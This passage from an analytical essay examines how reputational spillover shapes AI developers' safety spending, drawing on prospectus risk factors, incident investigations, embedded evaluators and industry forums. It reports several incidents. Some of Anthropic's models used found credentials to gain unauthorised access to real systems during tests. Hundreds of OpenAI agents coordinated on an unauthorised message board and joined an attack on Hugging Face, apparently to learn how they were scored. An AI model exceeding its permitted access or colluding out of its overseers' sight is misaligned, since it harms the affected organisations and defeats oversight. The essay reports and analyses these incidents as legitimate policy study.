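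Free-riding is less of a problem when an industry has few firms. A company as large as DuPont bears so much of the damage to the chemical industry's reputation that it may gain from improving that reputation even if smaller companies do nothing. The developers of the leading AI models are few and large, so the same might be true of each of them. The companies that deploy their models are more like the chemical industry, since there are thousands of them and each has little to lose from a fall in trust in AI.

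Penalties are harder for competitors to arrange themselves because, as King and Lenox point out, antitrust law often limits how far companies can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. A regulator can threaten penalties instead, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, concluded that the weaknesses of Responsible Care called for a different approach to regulating the chemical industry.

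Nuclear operators had another advantage over AI developers when they founded INPO, because most were utilities with regional monopolies and lost no customers by helping another operator fix a dangerous plant. AI developers sell to the same customers, so a developer that let a rival's engineers inspect its models would reveal its weaknesses, and perhaps its best ideas, to a company that could profit from both. Independent inspectors would reduce that risk, but they would need enough access to find problems and a regulator willing to act on their findings.

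## What AI developers disclose and do to protect their reputation

Before selling shares to the public, an American company must file a prospectus, the S-1, that explains the main risks to its business. Investors can sue if the prospectus misleads them. SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Anthropic both filed one in 2026, so two leading developers have had to describe in writing how a failure could harm them.

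### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic told investors in October that a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry". It said a public backlash and sweeping regulation could follow and hurt Anthropic even if its own models had done no harm (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

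This plainly states that a developer fears harmful spillover between companies. It doesn't distinguish lost customers from new rules, though recent events suggest that rules are the bigger danger. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's share of Ramp's business customers hardly changed, but California sued OpenAI.

Anthropic also warned that opposition to data centres could bring new requirements and charges. People who oppose a data centre because of its water and electricity use may not care whose models it runs, so a good safety record would give Anthropic little protection from their opposition. Two months before the filing, Gizmodo's *Anthropic is reportedly being upfront with would be investors about AI backlash* cited a CNBC report that the prospectus would treat public hostility to AI as a "key risk factor".

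Anthropic's own safety failures could be unusually damaging to it, because it courts business customers by stressing how careful it is. It disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. One model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also conceded that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got around them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

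Safety commitments can damage a reputation too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide it. Customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that extra safety testing could weaken Anthropic's competitive position. Anthropic therefore told investors that it could lose business by taking too little care or by taking more care than its rivals. It did not estimate the size of either loss, so these warnings don't show which one influences its decisions more.

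Reputation can add little to a developer's incentive to prevent the worst disasters, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If a developer worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of harm, its owners would bear at most a fifth of it, and they would lose nothing more if the harm were twice as large. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

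### SpaceX's filing

SpaceX's warnings are more specific about its own product. Grok has a "Spicy" mode for making images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice conversations. SpaceX acknowledges in its amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, that these modes carry a higher risk of reputational harm, sexual images of people who haven't consented, lawsuits, and a backlash from users or advertisers. It also discloses that regulators have cut off its access to certain markets in the past.

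SpaceX was still offering both modes when it wrote this, so it had apparently decided that they were worth the reputational risk it described. That decision is easier to understand if, as Bell reported, adult content makes up more than half of Grok's traffic.

OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) links Grok's explicit images to more than $500 million that SpaceX set aside for possible litigation losses. The OECD used AI to write that summary, and the reserve may also cover other cases. Even if all of it concerned Grok's images, it would be only about 4% of the $12.7 billion that SpaceX reported in capital spending on AI in 2025.

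SpaceX also warned that if it handled concerns about responsible AI badly, "public confidence in AI could be undermined" and fewer people might adopt its products. The same loss of confidence would hurt its rivals, but SpaceX had no reason to include their losses in its prospectus.

SpaceX also faces risk from companies it does not own. In a passage quoted by the Hacker News commenter jmalicki (2026), SpaceX tells investors that the conduct of Elon Musk and the other companies linked to him could help or harm its business, even when that conduct is unrelated to SpaceX. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) argues that these outside ties could threaten the company's government contracts. Economic models of shared brands assume that a name connects the products, but here the connection is Musk himself, so renaming a product would not remove it.

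### What a risk factor proves

Listing a danger as a risk factor shows that a company's managers and lawyers thought it worth naming, but not how likely they thought it was or whether they spent anything to prevent it. Adding another warning costs a company almost nothing. The Reuters reporters Satter, Wang and Dastin explain that American law requires these warnings, which also help protect a company from later lawsuits.

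The length of a list of risk factors is not much of a guide either. Anthropic's list runs to 69,800 words and the one in Meta's filing to 15,600, but the quantum-computing company Quantinuum's runs to 50,400. Companies going public commonly disclose long lists, according to Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Admissions about past incidents are stronger evidence than warnings about possible future ones, which any developer can make. Anthropic, for example, said that four of its models had broken into someone's computers.

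Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus is written to inform investors, so harm to outsiders belongs in it only if that harm could cost shareholders money. Reputation is limited as a safeguard in the same way, because it gives a company reason to prevent only the harms that could cost its shareholders money.

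A filing may understate how much a developer would give up for safety, because it is a sales document for investors as well as a legal one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety to sound like a normal company. If so, Anthropic's fear of alarming investors works against the reputation for care that it cultivates with customers.

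### Investigations after failures

Developers often publish an explanation after a failure, and the useful explanations describe a decision that the company would now make differently. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. It admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had thought the update seemed slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because other tests and early users' reactions looked good. OpenAI promised to treat such problems as a reason to block future launches. Blocking a launch costs money, so the promise is a real safety investment if OpenAI keeps it. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it does, because they seldom learn which launches a company has delayed.

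xAI's promises that spring did not prevent a worse failure. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It said it would publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees changing them without review and set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock. Less than two months later Grok praised Hitler, and xAI again blamed a change to its instructions. Publishing the prompts did let outsiders see some of what xAI had told Grok. But the other two measures were the ones that should have stopped a bad change or caught it quickly, and Grok's behaviour lasted 16 hours.

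An outside investigator has less reason than the developer to choose a flattering explanation. After the break-in at Hugging Face, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined what OpenAI's agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Rival developers run similar tests and can now check whether their own agents have found a way to communicate. An investigation like this can reduce risk across the industry even if OpenAI allowed it mainly to repair its reputation.

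### Outside evaluators

In autumn 2026 two developers went further and gave independent evaluators access before another failure occurred. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

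A month later OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

OpenAI acted after its own failure. Its announcement came nearly four months after it disclosed the break-in, and after a public dispute over three dismissed safety researchers. Anthropic acted after OpenAI's failure, but Anthropic's own models had also broken into real systems, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for an industry-wide slowdown in September. The company was also 11 days from filing its prospectus. Any of these could have prompted Anthropic's decision, so the timing is consistent with a response to spillover but doesn't show that spillover caused it.

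Evaluators can make failures rarer by finding faults that the developer has missed and by making it harder to hide faults that the developer has chosen not to fix. The second effect could be large. In the earlier example of two products under one name, raising the chance of exposure from 2% to 10% justified almost five times as much spending on care.

The size of that gain depends on what the developer may redact. If it may remove only passwords or design secrets, readers still learn what went wrong. A broad definition of "confidential" could remove the most important findings, and a delay could mean that customers see a warning only after a launch. The agreed scope also matters, because an evaluator cannot report on a system it has no permission to examine.

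None of the announced powers lets an evaluator stop a release. INPO's inspectors couldn't close a nuclear plant either, but they could go to a regulator that would. Embedded evaluators rely on publicity, and customers have seldom left a developer because of bad publicity about safety.

Letting evaluators in is also a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than slowing down. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will host evaluators even if other developers don't, but will limit the pace of its development only if the whole industry does. Any developer that cares about both its reputation and its market share would probably make the same choice.

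### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to promote safety research and common practices, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. When the Forum was founded, ChatGPT had been out for eight months, governments were discussing new rules, and several developers had just made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. No single failure preceded the Forum, and the founders were probably responding more to general fear of AI and the prospect of regulation than to anything one company had done.

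The Forum's most practical contribution is an agreement, announced in March 2025, under which members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one developer finds a way to get past its model's safeguards, the others can test for the same weakness. Sharing makes sense if members expect a rival's failure to hurt them. It also lets them fix problems before the public hears of them, which prevents harm but doesn't help customers tell careful members from careless ones.

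The Forum has also paid for outside research through its AI Safety Fund, which started in 2023 with more than $10 million from its members and several charities. Anthropic, which was much smaller then, now takes in $10 million about every 80 minutes, based on the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz gives for the third quarter of 2026.

The Forum's structure looks more like that of the early Responsible Care programme than that of INPO, because the Forum does not inspect or grade its members. Its small membership should limit free-riding, but xAI, the developer with some of the most publicised failures, had not joined by 2025.

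### Research that outsiders can see

A developer that wants credit for safety has a reason to favour work that outsiders will notice. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers into nine approaches. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published the papers between January 2022 and July 2024. The study also considers whether each approach would help a company's reputation, ease the burden of regulation or make its products more useful.

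Three kinds of research had few or no papers and, in their judgement, were unlikely to become more attractive to companies. One was the study of dangers that arise when many AI systems interact. Another was designing systems to be safe from the start instead of correcting them afterwards. The third was building "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem.

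The review is now dated, and part of its forecast has not held up. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), for instance, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and challenged other teams to find it. Such work can produce alarming headlines about the company's own models, but it may also help a company seeking a reputation for candour. The lack of research on interacting systems looks more serious now that 1,200 agents have used a shared message board.

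Paper counts are also a poor measure of spending. A company may keep security research private for good reasons, and one experiment on a large model can cost more than producing a dozen papers. Reputation could distort spending even if no one is dishonest. A $5 million study that earns praise would do more for a company's reputation than $5 million of routine system prompt checks that go unnoticed, even if the checks would prevent more harm.

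Later figures on safety spending are scarce. SpaceX's summary accounts divide capital spending into space, connectivity and AI, with no line for safety. No leading developer appears to publish an audited annual total for safety spending. Any such total would be hard to interpret, because the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests can also make it better at following ordinary ones.

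Public promises are a poor substitute for disclosure. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, citing unnamed sources, that the research team never received it and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests. OpenAI had broken up the team by the time of the report. The pledge immediately earned OpenAI good publicity, but nobody outside the company could measure whether the team received the computing power.

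Computing power and time may limit safety work more than cash does. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, but a chip that is testing one model cannot train the next at the same time. A useful disclosure would therefore give the share of computing power used for safety work and the number of weeks that work delayed each launch, both before and after a failure.

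### Reasons to conceal a problem

Fear of losing its reputation can also make a company hide its faults. Suppose a developer has found and fixed a flaw that nobody else knows about. Admitting the flaw would cost it 100 in lost business. If it stays silent and is found out, it will lose 200 in business and pay a fine of 100. Silence then has the lower expected cost if the chance of discovery is below about 33%. If within-company spillover doubles the lost business in both cases, admitting the flaw costs 200 and being found out costs 500, so the threshold rises to 40%. The fine stays at 100 while the lost business doubles, so a fixed fine deters concealment less when reputation is worth more.

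A rival's scandal can make a company more tempted to conceal its own problems. In 2018 Google discovered that a fault in its social network Google+ had left private profile data open to outside software developers, and it did not tell the public for about seven months. *Google Exposed User Data, Feared Repercussions of Disclosing to Public* (MacMillan and McMillan, 2018) describes an internal memo warning that disclosure would invite comparison with Facebook, then in trouble over data that had reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Google said it had found no evidence of misuse.

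Investors may suspect omissions as well. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC Investment Group, which advises union-linked pension funds, complained that SpaceX should have analysed whether staff departures had reduced xAI's value. The group owns no SpaceX shares and has criticised the company before.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is a harder case because the two sides disagree about what happened. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

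The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because they have not seen the full investigation or the communications. A company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information and still enforce it more strictly when the information is embarrassing. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if other employees now think that speaking frankly to them could get an employee fired. OpenAI announced its agreement with METR about a month later. That counts against the idea that it wanted to keep METR out, although a formal agreement also gives it more control over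 what METR sees and publishes.

Concealment can fail badly, as it did for Cruise. Nobody can say how often it works, because the known cases are by definition the ones in which it failed.

### Names, labels and other companies' brands

Developers can protect a product range by preventing failures. They can also use a label, a new name or someone else's brand to stop customers from connecting a failed product with the rest.

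OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview", and Google introduced Bard as an "experiment". Such labels lower expectations, and the crash experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that people blame a system less when they expected less of it. Releasing a product as a preview makes it safer only if the release comes with limits, such as a small number of users or a ban on risky actions. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users about two months after its launch, so its label did little to limit how many people a fault could affect.

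The names of Grok's modes have a similar function. Someone who turns on "Unhinged" has little reason to complain if the chatbot is rude, because the name warned them. But people whose photographs are altered by a user get no such warning, and SpaceX itself expects the harm from these modes to damage its reputation.

New names offer limited protection when the public knows who owns the product. Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini in February 2024, a year after Bard's error about the space telescope. Google was also introducing a more capable model, so the change may have had nothing to do with Bard's reputation. Within two weeks, Gemini's pictures of people caused another scandal.

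SpaceX, by contrast, bought the coding tool Cursor, which had a good reputation among programmers and no part in Grok's scandals, and had renamed it Grok Build by early December 2026, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026). A company that seriously feared spillover from Grok to its business products would have kept the names separate. SpaceX evidently thinks that a shared brand is more valuable than the protection separate names would give, or that programmers don't care what Grok posted on X.

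A developer is least visible to users when it sells through a deployer. Microsoft, for example, sells assistants that run on OpenAI's models under its own Copilot name, so many people who get a bad answer will blame Microsoft. The developer also gives up the credit for good answers, which makes the arrangement less attractive to a company that is proud of its safety record.

The deployer still knows whose model it uses. Anthropic told investors that it depends on a small number of customers and distribution channels for much of its revenue, and that losing even one large customer could hurt it. A developer in that position could suffer badly from a failure that the public never connects with it, if the deployer investigates the fault and can switch to another supplier.
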